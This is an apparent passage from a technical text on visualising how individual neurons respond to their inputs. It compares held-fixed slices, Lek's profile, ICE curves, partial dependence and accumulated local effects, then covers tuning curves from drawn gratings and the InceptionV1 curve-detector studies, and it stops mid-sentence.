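With ten inputs and ten possible values for each, a complete grid has ten billion points. A line plot covers ten of them. Drawing one line plot for every input, all through the same central point, covers 91 points. Adding a heat map for each of the 45 pairs of inputs brings the total to 3,736, which is fewer than one point in two million.

Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller (2017) point out in *Sliceplorer* that the number of line plots grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the number of heat maps grows with the square of that number. A small image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs and 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels. At one heat map per second, viewing every pair for a single neuron would take about three and a half days. All those maps would use the same background image for their held-fixed values, and a different background image would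 require another 306,936 maps.

Researchers can reduce the number of plots by choosing directions that matter to the neuron instead of single pixels. Paiton and colleagues used the pattern of a neuron's own weights as one axis of every heat map and an image at right angles to it as the other. They drew 600 maps for each of 100 neurons, with 900 images per map, or 54 million images in total. Every map was centred on the same uniform grey image, so even this thorough survey sampled only 600 planes per neuron, all through one point in a 256-dimensional space.

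Overlaying many slices in one plot shows the response at more held-fixed values, but the lines can obscure each other. Torsney-Weir and colleagues drew 500 slices along one input of a test function with five inputs. The lines overlapped so much that it was hard to tell whether each curve was bowl-shaped or whether some rose and others fell. A program had to group similar curves before they could see that one group fell throughout and another rose.

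### Choosing the range

The range of the varied input and the held-fixed values together determine whether a threshold is visible. In the first example, extending the plot from 2 to 3 would show the neuron becoming active even at x₂ = −1. But a wider range may include values that the network never receives in use. Asashiba and colleagues use the smallest and largest observed values, which is a sensible default. Even within that range, some inputs may be off-distribution, and these are more common when inputs are correlated. Paiton and colleagues base their range on the size of the weights and of the training images.

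The steps must also be fine enough to show every bend. Along a slice, each first-layer ReLU neuron switches on or off at most once. A second-layer neuron fed by 20 of them can have up to 20 bends in its total, and its own ReLU can add one more on each of the 21 straight pieces between them. A plot with ten points could miss most of these 41 possible bends. The bends move when the held-fixed values change, so a spacing that shows them all in one slice may miss some in another.

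The vertical scale can mislead too. If the neuron in the first example used a sigmoid instead of the ReLU, its activation at x₂ = −3 would rise from almost zero to about 0.0009 as x₁ went from −2 to 2. Plotting software that fits the axis to the data would stretch this rise over the full height of the graph. Using the same vertical scale for all of a neuron's slices avoids the problem.

### What a heat map adds

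A heat map of x₁ and x₂ contains the slices over x₁ for every plotted value of x₂, one in each row. For max(0, 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 2), the threshold appears as a slanting line, which is why the starting point moved. For |x₁ − x₂|, a dark valley runs along the diagonal where the inputs are equal, and the rising, falling and V-shaped slices are three cuts across it. A heat map can reveal any interaction between the two inputs it plots, within its range and resolution.

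A heat map of two inputs cannot show how either of them interacts with a third. Suppose a neuron takes three inputs that are each 0 or 1 and has the activation max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), so it is active only when all three are 1. With x₃ held at 0, the heat map of x₁ and x₂ is blank. With x₃ held at 1, one of its four cells is nonzero. If the held input is always 0, the heat maps for all three pairs of inputs are blank, and a reader could conclude that the neuron never responds.

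This is a three-way interaction, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define as an effect that can't be reproduced by adding functions that each leave out at least one of the three inputs. They built a test problem with 100 inputs, only eight of which mattered. Its largest term multiplied three factors, one for each of the first three inputs, and was high only when all three inputs were high. By their formula, the peak of that term over x₁ and x₂ is about 8.2 when x₃ is 0.9, its highest value, and about 0.4 when x₃ is 0. A heat map of x₁ and x₂ with x₃ held at 0 would therefore make a strong joint effect look weak.

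Friedman and Popescu also measured how much accuracy a model loses when it leaves out interactions. They fitted one model that could combine inputs and another that could only add up a separate curve for each input. The first model's error in recovering the true function was 0.18 and the second's was 0.43, on a scale where always guessing the median scores 1. In this problem, even a perfect set of one-input curves would have left out much of the function.

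### What one slice can prove

A slice shows how the neuron responds to the varied input at the chosen held-fixed values. If the activation rises between two plotted points, the neuron depends on that input, even if other slices are flat. If the activation rises in one slice and falls in another, the direction of the input's effect depends on the held-fixed values.

A flat slice is only weak evidence that a neuron ignores the input. The threshold may lie outside the plotted range, the held-fixed values may have switched off the neurons that carry the input's effect, or two effects may cancel. Liu and Hiabu (2026) show in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that cancellation also affects SHAP, a widely used method that scores each input's contribution to one prediction. An input's own effect and its share of the interactions can have opposite signs and add up to zero, so a score of zero does not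 show that the input is irrelevant.

A rising slice also does not prove that the effect is always positive. Goldstein and colleagues modelled house prices in Boston and varied the average age of the homes in each district. Older housing tended to raise the predicted price in districts where homes had more rooms than the median, and tended to lower the price elsewhere. A slice from one district with larger homes would therefore have given the wrong sign for many others.

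First-layer neurons are an exception. With ReLU or a sigmoid, changing the held-fixed values only shifts a rising or falling slice sideways, so one rising slice shows that the weight on x₁ is positive and that the activation never falls as x₁ increases. If a slice is flat, the weight shows whether the neuron ignores the input completely, which it does if the weight is zero. A deeper neuron is certain to ignore an input if every path from the input to the neuron passes through a weight of zero. Trained networks seldom have so many zero weights, and without them a claim that the neuron ignores the input has to be checked for every combination of the other inputs.

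## Ways of choosing the held-fixed values

Methods of choosing the held-fixed values range from using one central point to building curves from a whole dataset. Statisticians and scientists devised most of them to plot a model's final output, such as a predicted price. They also work for a single neuron because its activation is a function of the network's input too, so we can record the activation instead of the model's prediction.

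The second-layer neuron with activation |x₁ − x₂| shows how much the choice matters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are rescaled readings from two thermometers on the same wall. Let x₁ be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let x₂ equal x₁ plus noise uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. On such data, the activation averages 0.05 and never exceeds 0.1. The pair x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for which the activation is 2, never occurs.

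### Zeros and means

The simplest choices are to set every held input to zero or to its average in the training data. In the example, the average of x₂ is 0, so both choices give the V-shaped slice |x₁|. Only the part of the slice with x₁ between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the plotted range, uses pairs of readings that could occur.

Setting each held-fixed input to its average can produce a combination unlike any in the real data. Suppose a network receives the time of day as the position of the tip of a 24-hour clock's hand, with one input for the horizontal position and one for the vertical. Over a full day both inputs average 0, which puts the tip at the centre of the clock, where it never is. A yes-or-no input coded as 1 or 0 might average 0.4, a value it never takes. Holding inputs at zero causes a similar problem when zero is an unusual value for them.

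Setting an input to its average also gives a different result from averaging the activation over that input's values. With x₁ at 0 and x₂ at its average, the activation is 0. If we keep x₁ at 0 and average the activation over every value of x₂ in the data, the result is about 0.5.

### Quantiles and Lek's profile

Sovan Lek and colleagues published a method with several sets of held-fixed values in 1996, in a paper on neural networks in ecology. R-bloggers' *Sensitivity analysis for neural networks* explains the procedure, known as Lek's profile, and provides code for it. The user varies one input from its smallest to its largest observed value, in 100 steps by default. All the other inputs stay at their minimum, then at their 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and finally at their maximum, which gives six curves:

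a_q(x₁) = a(x₁, Q₂(q), …, Qₙ(q)), for q = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1

Qⱼ(q) is the value of input j below which a fraction q of the data lies. The six curves for the thermometer neuron are as follows.

| x₂ held at | Value | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = −0.5 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0.5 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 20th percentile | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
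| 40th percentile | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 60th percentile | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 80th percentile | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The low point of the curve moves as x₂ changes, so the profile shows the interaction, which a single slice at the mean would not. But most of each curve still comes from impossible pairs of input values. The largest value in the table, 2.1, is 21 times the neuron's highest activation on real data.

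When more than one input is held fixed, their values may also form a combination that rarely or never occurs in the data. Suppose a third input, x₃, always equals −x₂. The 80th percentile of both x₂ and x₃ is 0.6, so Lek's profile sets both to 0.6, although real data with x₂ = 0.6 would have x₃ = −0.6. Even independent inputs rarely take extreme values together. The chance that ten of them are all in their top fifth is about one in ten million.

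NeuralNetTools, Marcus Beck's package for the programming language R, offers cluster centres as an alternative for correlated inputs. K-means sorts the data points into k groups of similar points, and the average of each group is its centre. The package draws one curve per group, with the held inputs set to their values at that group's centre. If x₃ is always −x₂ in the data, the same is true at every centre, so the held values are consistent with each other.

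The varied input may still not fit with values taken from cluster centres. If k-means splits the thermometer data into two groups, the centres have x₂ near −0.5 and 0.5, but x₁ still runs from −1 to 1 on both curves. Nine-tenths of each curve uses impossible pairs of x₁ and x₂, the same share as when x₂ was held at its mean. The user must also choose the number of groups, and the centre of a group with a hollow middle resembles none of its members.

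### A fine sweep of quantiles in poplar trees

Champigny, Unda and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from methylomes*, used a much finer version of Lek's profile. They trained networks to predict properties of balsam poplar trees from methylation, a chemical mark on cytosine, one of the four bases of DNA. One network used the methylation levels of 14 cytosines to distinguish leaf tissue from xylem, the tissue that forms wood, and classified all 33 test samples correctly.

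For each cytosine, the study tried 99 levels, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data. It combined each level with 99 quantile settings for the other 13 cytosines and recorded the activations of the output neurons. This gave 99 × 99 = 9,801 combinations per cytosine and 137,214 in all. A complete grid with 99 levels for each of the 14 cytosines would have about 9 × 10²⁷ combinations.

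For all 14 cytosines, the leaf probability peaked at a lower methylation level than the xylem probability. At two of them, however, the real leaf samples were on average more methylated than the xylem samples. Champigny and colleagues suggested that, for these two, the network seemed to have learned features found in a minority of samples.

The held-fixed values may have contributed to this mismatch. The sweep used only 99 settings for the 13 held cytosines, so they must all have moved through their quantiles together. A typical leaf sample would have low levels at 12 cytosines and high levels at two, and no combination in the sweep has that pattern. Curves based on the real samples would have shown whether the leaf peak stayed at the lower level.

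### One curve for every data point

Copying the held inputs from real data ensures that they at least occur together. The individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, of Goldstein and colleagues does this separately for each data point. If hⁱ stands for the values of all the held inputs at data point i, its curve is:

ICEᵢ(x₁) = a(x₁, hⁱ)

A dataset of 1,000 inputs gives 1,000 curves. Each curve passes through one real input, at that input's original value of x₁, and every other point on the curve is a combination of values that the dataset may not contain. Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking the real input on each curve so that readers can see which parts of the plot extrapolate beyond the data.

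For the thermometer neuron, the ICE plot is a row of V-shaped curves, one per data point, each with its tip at that point's value of x₂. All the marks lie close to the tips, at a height of 0.1 or less. The long arms show that the neuron responds strongly when its inputs disagree, and the lack of marks on them shows that such disagreement almost never occurs in the data.

Goldstein and colleagues also applied the method to a small neural network with three hidden neurons, which predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. They varied the pH, a measure of acidity. The average curve rose in a straight line, as did most of the curves for high-alcohol wines. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted score first fell as the pH increased and then rose. No marks appeared on the rising part of those curves, so the rise was an extrapolation, probably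 driven by the trend among the high-alcohol wines. Without the marks, a reader might have mistaken the rise for a finding about low-alcohol wines.

Goldstein and colleagues describe an earlier method by Plate and colleagues (2000) as the closest to ICE. Plate and colleagues drew a scatterplot of a network's predictions for each input, using points sampled from the input space. They demonstrated the method on a network that modelled how smoking and drinking affect the risk of lung cancer.

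Sampling points from the input space can produce combinations of values that the dataset lacks, which helps someone who wants to explore the whole function. These points may be less useful for showing typical cases. For example, if heavy smokers also tend to drink, uniform sampling would include too many heavy smokers who never drink.

### Partial dependence

Averaging the ICE curves gives partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001:

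PD(x₁) = (1/N) × [a(x₁, h¹) + a(x₁, h²) + … + a(x₁, hᴺ)]

To compute one point of the curve, we give x₁ the same value in all N rows of the dataset, leave the other columns unchanged, run the network on every row and average the activations. We then repeat for each value of x₁ on the plot.

For the thermometer neuron, the result is very close to (1 + x₁²)/2, a smooth bowl with a height of about 0.5 at the centre and about 1 at the edges. Each data point's ICE curve is instead a sharp V, with a slope of −1 on the left side and 1 on the right. At x₁ = 0.5, three-quarters of these curves are rising and a quarter are falling, so their average has a slope of 0.5.

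Most of the bowl's height comes from inputs that never occur. When x₁ is 0, only a tenth of the x₂ values in the data form a possible pair with it, meaning they lie within 0.1 of x₁. These pairs contribute 0.005 of the average of 0.5, or 1%, and impossible pairs contribute the other 99%.

The average can also hide interactions, as it did for the decision-tree model in which rising and falling lines cancelled out. Goldstein and colleagues note that Friedman himself recommended the plot for inputs that do not interact too strongly with the others.

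Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed that partial dependence can be unreliable for neural networks when inputs are correlated. He generated 200 data points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with a response of x₁ + x₂² plus a little noise, and trained a network with ten hidden neurons. He repeated this 50 times with new data. The networks typically explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation in held-out data, about as much as the noise allowed. Yet many of the partial-dependence curves were too far from the true straight line for x₁ and parabola for x₂ to be of much use for finding either.

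The networks had learned the response well along the line where the data lay, but they differed from one another in the two corners without data, where one input is large and the other small. Partial dependence averages over both corners.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed a method that stays closer to the data, accumulated local effects, or ALE. A journal version with Jingyu Zhu as co-author followed in 2020. The procedure has four steps:

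1. Divide the observed range of x₁ into K intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of data points.
2. For each data point, find the activation with x₁ moved to the upper edge of its interval and with x₁ moved to the lower edge, leaving the other inputs unchanged. Subtract the second activation from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

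If z₀, z₁, …, z_K are the edges of the intervals and n_k is the number of points in interval k, the curve up to the edge z_m is:

ALE(z_m) = Σ (from k = 1 to m) (1/n_k) × Σ (over points i in interval k) [a(z_k, hⁱ) − a(z_{k−1}, hⁱ)] − constant

For example, suppose two days in the thermometer data have x₁ = 0.41, which lies in the interval from 0.40 to 0.42. The first day has x₂ = 0.35 and the second has x₂ = 0.47. Moving x₁ from the lower edge of the interval to the upper edge, with x₂ held fixed, raises the activation from 0.05 to 0.07 on the first day and lowers it from 0.07 to 0.05 on the second, so the average change is zero. Since x₂ is as likely to be above x₁ as below it, the changes cancel in every interval, and the ALE curve is flat.

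A simpler way to stay close to the data is to average the actual activations of the points in each interval. Apley calls the result a marginal plot and warns that it mixes up the effects of correlated inputs. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₂) ignores x₁, but its marginal plot over x₁ would rise because x₂ rises with x₁. In an ALE plot, each difference is between two activations computed at the same x₂, so the effect of x₂ cancels and the curve is flat.

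ALE also needs fewer runs of the network. For a line plot, it takes two runs per data point regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence takes one run per data point for every plotted value of x₁. Apley calculates that with 50 values per input, partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs as ALE for a line plot and 625 times as many for a heat map.

In Apley's experiment with 50 networks, all the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola. The method still has weaknesses:

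- **Opposite effects can cancel.** The thermometer neuron's local slopes are −1 and 1, and the flat ALE curve shows only their average of zero. Plotting the spread of the slopes as well would reveal that the neuron is sensitive to x₁.
- **Chance errors accumulate.** With 200 data points and 50 intervals, each interval has only four points, and their changes rarely cancel exactly. The right-hand end of the thermometer curve would typically lie about 0.1 above or below the left-hand end.
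- **Wide intervals bring back impossible inputs.** If an interval ran from 0 to 0.5, a day with both readings near 0 would have its first reading moved to 0.5, which is far outside the data.
- **The total can exceed any realistic change.** If the second thermometer always read higher than the first, by up to 0.2, then raising x₁ slightly would usually bring the readings together. With narrow intervals, the ALE curve would fall by nearly 2 across the plot, although no activation on real data would exceed 0.2.

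### Why the curves differ

The table shows four curves for the thermometer neuron, all computed without error.

| Curve | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = −0.5 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0.5 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ held at its mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Mean activation on real data | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ALE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

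The mean activation on real data is the activation we can expect from the neuron on a day when the first thermometer shows a given reading. This expected activation is always 0.05 because the second thermometer nearly agrees with the first at every temperature.

Partial dependence is the neuron's average activation over all days if the first thermometer jammed at that reading while the second kept working. This average is the height of the bowl at that reading. The two thermometers would disagree on most days, and by more on average if the first had jammed at an extreme value.

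ALE measures the effect of a slight change in the first reading on an ordinary day. A small increase is as likely to narrow the gap between the thermometers as to widen it, so the average effect is zero, and adding up these averages also gives zero.

Partial dependence or the ICE curves are therefore better for finding out whether the neuron can detect a fault. The other two curves would make the neuron appear independent of x₁, although it depends on x₁ at every point.

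It is not always clear which curve is more useful. Apley considers the function x₁x₂, where the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Partial dependence is zero for every x₁, because the average of x₂ is zero. For ALE, the local slope in x₁ is x₂, which averages ρx₁ among data points with that value of x₁. Adding up these slopes and centring the curve gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. (Apley prints a curve of the same shape that is twice as tall.) He argues that neither curve is clearly more meaningful, and that with such a strong interaction people need to look at both inputs together.

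### Changing neighbouring inputs together

When inputs are strongly correlated, another option is to vary several together. Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026), in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, applied this to the spectra of planets around other stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb starlight at particular wavelengths. Astronomers use the resulting spectrum to estimate how much of each gas is present, a calculation called retrieval. A trained neural network can do this much faster than the usual method of repeated physical simulation.

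One way to find out which wavelengths a network relies on is to change the value at one wavelength and leave the others as observed, which traces part of an ICE curve. Clarke and colleagues point out that this can create spectra that no atmosphere would produce. For example, a very high value at 4.3 micrometres arises only when carbon dioxide dominates the atmosphere, and the values at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres would be high too. If only the 4.3 micrometre value is raised, the network's response may not match its response to any physical change.

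To fix this, they add a smooth bump to the spectrum. The chosen wavelength changes most, a wavelength 0.05 micrometres away changes half as much, and one 0.1 micrometres away changes a sixteenth as much. They set the bump's width by measuring, in simulated spectra, how quickly the correlation between wavelengths fades as they get further apart. For the gases that the retrievals could measure well, the important wavelengths matched those physics would predict.

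The bump makes the changed spectra more plausible but not fully physical. In the carbon dioxide example, the values at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres would move by only about 6% of the change at 4.3. Sulphur dioxide absorbs at 3.65 and 4.04 micrometres, but a bump at one leaves the value at the other unchanged. Clarke and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to link the network's output to particular regions of the spectrum, which would be harder if the values at all of a gas's absorption wavelengths changed together.

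For the thermometer neuron, the same idea would mean raising both readings by the same amount. The gap between them would not change, so the activation would stay at its original value. This would show that the activation does not depend on the temperature itself, which none of the four curves in the table shows directly.

### The dispute over extrapolation

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue against using ICE and partial dependence on flexible models with correlated inputs. (A later version, with Siyu Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.) They also object to the common practice of measuring an input's importance by shuffling its values among the data points. If a model's inputs include a person's sex and whether they are pregnant, shuffling the pregnancy values tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant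 women.

One test of the problem used data generated from a weighted sum of ten inputs, so the true curve for every input was a straight line. Two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, and the networks trained on the data had 20 hidden neurons. The ICE curves for one of the two correlated inputs strayed considerably from the true line, even after averaging over 50 simulations.

Extrapolation causes trouble when the function can bend differently outside the data, as the activation of a deeper neuron can. Correlation between inputs is not enough to cause this trouble. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model, every ICE and partial-dependence curve has a slope equal to the input's weight, however correlated the inputs are. The same is true of a first-layer neuron's total before its activation function is applied.

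Later work has continued the criticism. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) write that extrapolation errors occur in all non-trivial ways of measuring an input's importance. Their proposals include restricted designs for ALE plots. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a survey of engineering models, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) also list highly correlated inputs among the conditions that standard explanation methods often handle poorly.

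The reply to the critics is that an ICE or partial-dependence curve describes the model accurately even where it misrepresents the data. Goldstein and colleagues distinguish studying a fitted model, whose curves determine its future predictions, from studying the process that generated the data.

In Goldstein and colleagues' wine example, the curves rose for some wines and fell for others, which proved that the network had an interaction involving pH. To test whether the wines had one too, they made 19 artificial datasets without this interaction, trained a network on each, and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. The real plot was easy to confuse with one of the others, so they judged the evidence for an interaction in the wines only modest.

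Clarke and colleagues similarly distinguish the wavelengths that carry information about a gas from the wavelengths that a given retrieval uses. The two sets match when the retrieval is accurate. When they differ, only tests on the retrieval itself can show which wavelengths it uses.

The reply is stronger for a hidden neuron than for a model's output. A predicted price can differ from the house's actual price, but a hidden neuron's activation is not usually an estimate of anything that someone has measured, so there is no true curve to compare its partial dependence with. Removing an input and retraining the model, one of the alternatives that Hooker and Mentch recommend, is also of little help here because it produces a different network, which may have no neuron corresponding to the original.

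The critics are right that a curve can mislead people about how a neuron behaves in use. The thermometer neuron never exceeds 0.1 on real data, but its partial dependence reaches 1, so someone who saw only that curve might expect large activations every day. An ICE plot with its real inputs marked avoids this mistake and still shows the response to a jammed thermometer, so it is a good first plot for a neuron with correlated inputs. The marks help less in high dimensions, where real inputs are so sparse that nearly all the unmarked points on a curve are extrapolations.

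## Controlled stimuli in image networks

Plots over single pixels reveal little about a neuron in an image network. Suppose a ReLU neuron takes a 7 × 7 patch of pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and has a weight of 0.1 for every pixel and a bias of −2. On a black image, its total before the ReLU is −2. Turning one pixel white raises the total to −1.9, and turning two white raises it to −1.8, so every one-pixel line plot and two-pixel heat map around the black image shows only zeros. Turning the whole patch white gives an activation of 2.9.

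Experimenters vary a property of a drawn image, such as the angle of a line, which changes many pixels together. Plotting a neuron's activation against that property gives a tuning curve like the ones neuroscientists draw for nerve cells. The comparison has some basis, since *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* notes that first-layer neurons in trained image networks often respond selectively to the angle and spacing of stripes, as cells in the primary visual cortex do.

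### Designing the experiment

The experimenter starts by choosing a family of images that a formula can draw. A common choice is the grating, a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, drew gratings with this formula:

I(x, y) = 0.5 + (c/2) × sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)

Here I is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y), θ is the orientation of the grating, and c is its contrast. The spatial frequency, f, is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, and the phase, φ, shifts the stripes sideways. With full contrast, f = 0.05 and φ = 0, turning the grating from 0° to 60° changes the pixel at (10, 0) from mid-grey to white and the pixel at (5, 0) from white to light grey. Changing θ therefore changes several pixels at once, which moves the image along a curved path through pixel space.

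The next choice is a grid of values. A grating looks the same after half a turn, apart from its phase, so its orientations only need to cover 180 degrees. *IRIS* (2026), a study of image networks called vision transformers, used 36 orientations, five spatial frequencies and four phases, or 720 images. These networks cut an image into square patches, and the study kept its stripes wide enough to avoid aliasing, in which fine stripes register as coarser ones. Other stimulus families need different grids. For example, *Beyond topography* (2025) used a wedge at 36 angles and rings of 13 radii.

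The experimenter also needs to decide how to set the properties that the plot does not vary, such as position, contrast, background and phase. For each property, the experimenter can use a single value (as *IRIS* did for contrast), average the neuron's activation over several values, or use the value that gives the highest activation.

The number of phases averaged at each orientation can affect the curve. Suppose a ReLU neuron's total is cos φ for gratings at the orientation that excites it most. Its average activation over all phases is about 0.32. With only four phases, the average is 0.25 if one of them is the neuron's best phase and about 0.35 if the best phase falls midway between two of them. Two neurons that differ only in phase could have peaks that differ by 41%. With 16 phases, the difference shrinks to about 2%. Without the ReLU, positive and negative values would cancel, and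 the average would be zero at every orientation.

### Two rules in one study

Lima and colleagues trained networks to predict the activity of nerve cells in the primary visual cortex of mice, using videos and recordings from three freely moving animals. They compared eight designs that differed in the visual encoder, the part that turns each video frame into 108 numbers. They treated each of these numbers as a neuron's activation and showed every encoder 2,048 full-contrast gratings, one for each combination of 16 orientations, 16 phases and 8 spatial frequencies.

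Each point on the orientation curve is the mean of 128 activations across phases and spatial frequencies. The result is a partial-dependence curve computed over an evenly spaced grid instead of a dataset.

For contrast, they instead began by finding each neuron's preferred orientation, the one with the highest activation, and then its preferred spatial frequency at that orientation. They held both fixed, varied the contrast in eight steps from 0 to 1, and averaged only over phase. Each point is the mean of 16 activations.

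To illustrate how the rules differ, the table gives an invented neuron's activations for stimuli at two orientations and two spatial frequencies. All activations are at full contrast and averaged over phase.

| Stripes | 0° | 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 | 0 |
| Fine | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

In the table, the neuron responds to coarse stripes only at 0° and to fine stripes only at 90°. The orientation curve, which comes from the bottom row, misleadingly suggests that the neuron responds half as strongly at 90° as at 0°. The contrast curve would use coarse stripes at 0°, the neuron's best grating, so it would not show how contrast affects the response to fine stripes at 90°.

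Averaging bases every neuron's orientation curve on the same images, which makes neurons easy to compare, but it can hide an interaction between orientation and frequency. Holding the other parameters at each neuron's preferred values avoids filling the contrast curve with gratings that barely affect the neuron. However, these fixed values differ from neuron to neuron, so two contrast curves may describe responses to different gratings.

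The study also tested how well a linear classifier could judge orientation or detect a faint target using the numbers from each encoder or network. Across the designs, the contrast at which neurons reached half their maximum response correlated strongly with success at detecting the target (r = 0.83). Orientation selectivity correlated more weakly with success at judging orientation (r = 0.31), and this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The weak correlation is not surprising, because a classifier can combine many weakly selective neurons. Averaging over frequency may also have hidden some of the selectivity.

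### Reducing a curve to one number

With thousands of neurons, researchers usually summarise each tuning curve by a score. Lima and colleagues subtracted the curve's minimum from every point, leaving a height rₒ at each orientation θₒ, and computed:

selectivity = |Σ rₒ e^(2iθₒ)| / Σ |rₒ|

The score treats the neuron's activation at each orientation, minus its minimum activation, as the length of an arrow pointing at twice the orientation's angle, so that 0° and 180° count as the same. It is the length of the arrows' vector sum divided by the sum of their lengths. A neuron scores 1 if its activation rises above the minimum at only one orientation. A neuron that responds equally to horizontal and vertical stripes, and to nothing in between, scores 0 because its two arrows cancel. Because the minimum is subtracted, the score doesn't reflect how large the variation is relative to the activation.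 A neuron with an activation of 10.1 at one orientation and 10 at all the others scores 1, although its activation varies by only 1%.

*TAVAE* (2026), which describes a model of the visual cortex, used a fitted curve instead. For each neuron, the study averaged responses over phase, then fitted a single smooth bump and a constant. It called the neuron orientation selective if the bump's R², the share of the variation it explained, was at least 0.5 higher than the constant's. The best-fitting constant always has an R² of zero, so the bump had to explain at least half of the variation. Of the 1,799 neurons, 1,415 were selective. A neuron with two equal peaks could fail this test even though it responds to orientation.

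A third kind of score can detect repeated peaks. *Beyond topography* split each neuron's 36 wedge responses into waves with one to five cycles per turn, and labelled the neuron by its strongest wave. One cycle indicates a single preferred direction, and two indicate similar responses to wedges half a turn apart.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known study that used drawn stimuli. It focused on ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. Each neuron appeared to respond to curves facing a particular way. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each "neuron" has one copy per position. A typical 3b curve neuron was active at only about 10% of positions.

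The group drew curves of varying orientation and curvature. A curve that bulges to one side looks different after half a turn, so its orientations cover the full 360 degrees. Heat maps of a neuron's activation across these two properties showed a bright region near the orientation and curvature of the image that a computer search had found to excite the neuron most. Activations reached 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on real images.

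The bright region was roughly triangular, because each neuron accepted a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the stimuli, since a tight curve contains many directions and a full circle all of them, while a nearly straight line contains few. The triangle also had thin streaks, where a barely visible change in the drawing changed the activation by several standard deviations. A coarse grid could miss these streaks, which show that the response is less smooth than a simple bump.

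Each neuron also responded somewhat to suitably oriented straight edges, so any shape with the right orientation might excite it. To test this, the group drew angles made of two straight lines. The heat map had two thin bands, one for each arm of the angle, at the orientations where that arm lined up with the neuron's preferred curve. Activation was highest where the bands met. When the group rounded the corner in stages, the peak grew stronger at each stage. This is good evidence that curvature itself matters, at least compared with angles. Further tests with filled shapes and different colours supported the view that the neurons largely ignore such differences.

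A year later, *Curve Circuits* (2021) described a small network that the group had built by hand from ideas it had found in InceptionV1's weights. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's did, over a range of radii and orientations. This supports the group's account of how InceptionV1 detects curves, but the comparison used only drawn curves, so it did not test whether the two sets of neurons respond similarly to other images.

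### How the neurons divide the angles

To see how the ten neurons work together, Cammarata and colleagues rotated real images that excited them and recorded all ten activations at each angle. Each neuron's activation had a single peak across the angles, and as one neuron's activation fell, another's rose. Comparing neurons with neighbouring peaks can resolve the ambiguity that Kriegeskorte and Wei described for single cells, because each neuron responds more to curves turned towards its own peak.

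The neurons' peaks are unevenly spaced. Ten evenly spaced neurons would have peaks 36 degrees apart, but the drawn curves revealed two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations, partly fill the gaps.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) repeated the test on weighted combinations of neurons identified by a second network, and several of these combinations responded at the missing orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used the same kind of drawings and found a group of combinations that together respond to curves at every orientation. The gaps among single neurons therefore do not mean that the layer lacks information about those angles.

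Curve neurons also differ from layer to layer. Two layers before 3b, they have a weak secondary response to curves facing the opposite way, which Cammarata and colleagues call an echo. Some curve neurons in the layer just before 3b have echoes too, but those in 3b do not.

### Polar plots and several conditions

Cammarata and colleagues compared these layers with radial tuning curves, which wrap the horizontal axis into a circle and so remove the artificial break between 359° and 0°. The direction from the centre shows the stimulus's orientation, and the distance shows the activation.

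Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, used a similar plot for a network that takes no images. Its inputs encode the angle of a movement and whether the eye, the hand or both make it, and the network must report both facts. For each hidden neuron, they drew the point

activation × (cos θ, sin θ)

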